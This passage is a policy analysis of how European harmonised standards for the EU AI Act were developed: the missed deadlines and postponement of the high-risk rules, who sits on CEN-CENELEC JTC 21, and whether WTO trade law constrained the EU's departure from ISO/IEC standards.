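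| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | First request, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| June 2025 | New request, with a deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the rules on high-risk systems |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes effect as a harmonised standard |
| 28 February 2027 | The request expires |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
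| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products |

CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. At JTC 21's November 2025 meeting, Commission officials blamed the delays on a shortage of technical expertise. The JRC had earlier pointed to difficulty agreeing on what the standards should cover. The two causes probably reinforce each other, since the same European specialists often work in both JTC 21 and SC 42.

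In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC had the committee set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025). They also allowed publication after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual second ballot. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reports. The working group on the risk management standard had already set aside material for a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the standard sooner, and planned to return to that material in 2026.

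The EU then postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to start applying on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the late standards as one reason for the delay. It also moved machinery out of the main system, and the Commission must now write requirements for AI into the EU's separate machinery law.

EN 18286 became the first harmonised standard under the Act when the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers duties that do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The other requested standards were still in development in late October 2026, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline has since been updated. Drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity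 had gone out by the summer. The mandate for any unfinished work ends in February 2027 unless the Commission extends its request or makes a new one.

None of this covers the most capable general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them and instead pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice. Following the code does not give a developer the presumption of conformity.

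### Who sits on JTC 21

National delegations do most of the work in JTC 21, as they do in SC 42. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, and Japan and Canada sent observers. The non-profits included Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online. SaferAI, which works on risks from advanced AI, took part through national delegations, which gives it more influence because only national bodies vote.

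Trade unions have complained about this arrangement for years. In slides for a January 2026 event, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC pointed out that it did not have an expert for each of the 34 national members. It described its formal right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". In a newsletter, ETUC (2025) described technical standard-setting as "primarily for business and by business". It considered this normal but wanted other groups to be able to take part when a standard affects them.

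The newsletter that reported JTC 21's survey of its participants gave no figures. Corporate Europe Observatory had raised the mix of experts with the Commission before complaining to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman acknowledged that the Commission's reply, sent in February 2026, had clarified several points about its role. In November the Ombudsman still called for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

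The consumer body ANEC has a more positive view of EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC worked on the standard from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements. The October 2025 draft includes an annex on consulting affected people about their rights, but the annex is informative, so companies need not follow it.

The European texts probably demand more because of the law that JTC 21 has to support and the Commission's power to refuse a text that doesn't support it. The absence of industry can't explain the difference if business has strong influence in both committees.

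### The charge of protectionism

While the Act was still a proposal, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, criticised the EU's approach in *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards*. ITIF accused the EU of ignoring years of ISO/IEC work to favour its own companies, in breach of its WTO commitments. It objected mainly to common specifications, which it called mandatory rules that officials can write behind closed doors. It warned that the EU could set an impossible deadline for standards and then use the delay as an excuse to write its own specifications.

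Events have only partly confirmed this. The June 2025 request did allow just ten weeks, although CEN and CENELEC had been working on the subject since 2023. But when they missed that deadline, the EU postponed its law, and the July 2026 regulation lists common specifications among the things that were late. The final Act also doesn't make common specifications mandatory, since providers may use an equivalent solution.

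ITIF also argues that standards don't contain values, so Europe could put its values in its laws and leave the standards to ISO and IEC. The dispute over risk is a good counterexample, because whether a standard covers harm to the company or harm to the public depends on a choice about whom to protect. An engineer who follows a standard that covers only harm to the company may never look for harm to the public.

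The accusation about the WTO is more serious, but its strength depends on which document a complainant challenges. Common specifications would be the easiest target, because the Commission would write them. Harmonised standards come from non-governmental bodies and remain voluntary, so they fall mainly under the TBT Agreement's code of practice for standards bodies. Under the code, these bodies are also supposed to use international standards as a basis and avoid duplicating international work, but JTC 21 has written its own texts on subjects that SC 42 had already covered.

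However, the code, like Article 2.4, makes an exception for international standards that are ineffective or inappropriate, and it gives "an insufficient level of protection" as an example. That is close to the JRC's argument. Neither ISO/IEC 23894 nor ISO/IEC 42001 seems an effective way to ensure that every high-risk system protects the people it affects.

A complainant's best reply would be that prEN 18228 also lets companies set their own limits, so ISO/IEC 42001 cannot be inadequate merely because it has no fixed limits. The EU could answer that its text requires companies to assess harm to people and links each clause to a legal duty. It could also cite *US – COOL*, where the United States defeated the Article 2.4 claim even though its own labels did not fully achieve their aim. The EU would have a good chance of winning, particularly because a company can comply with both texts at once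 and the complainant bears the burden of proof.

### Whether trade law held Europe back

Trade law's preference for international standards does not seem to have restrained the EU on any point that mattered to it. JTC 21 adopted international texts, but the existing agreements and the saving in work are enough to explain why. Keeping harmonised standards voluntary makes the EU's position at the WTO easier to defend, but the EU adopted that model for product laws in 1985, ten years before the TBT Agreement took effect.

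Europe is also an easy case because SC 42's texts are so general that they hardly conflict with stricter rules. The EU never had to choose between its law and an international standard that clearly allowed what that law forbids. If ISO/IEC 42001 had stated that developers may always certify their own systems, the Commission would have faced a harder decision over the outside assessments that the Act sometimes requires.

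Few other governments could write their own AI standards. The EU could call on hundreds of experts, and its market is large enough that companies will put up with an extra standard. Even so, the standards took so long to write that the EU postponed its high-risk rules by at least a year. A country with a handful of AI specialists is more likely to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, because it has too few people to write an alternative.
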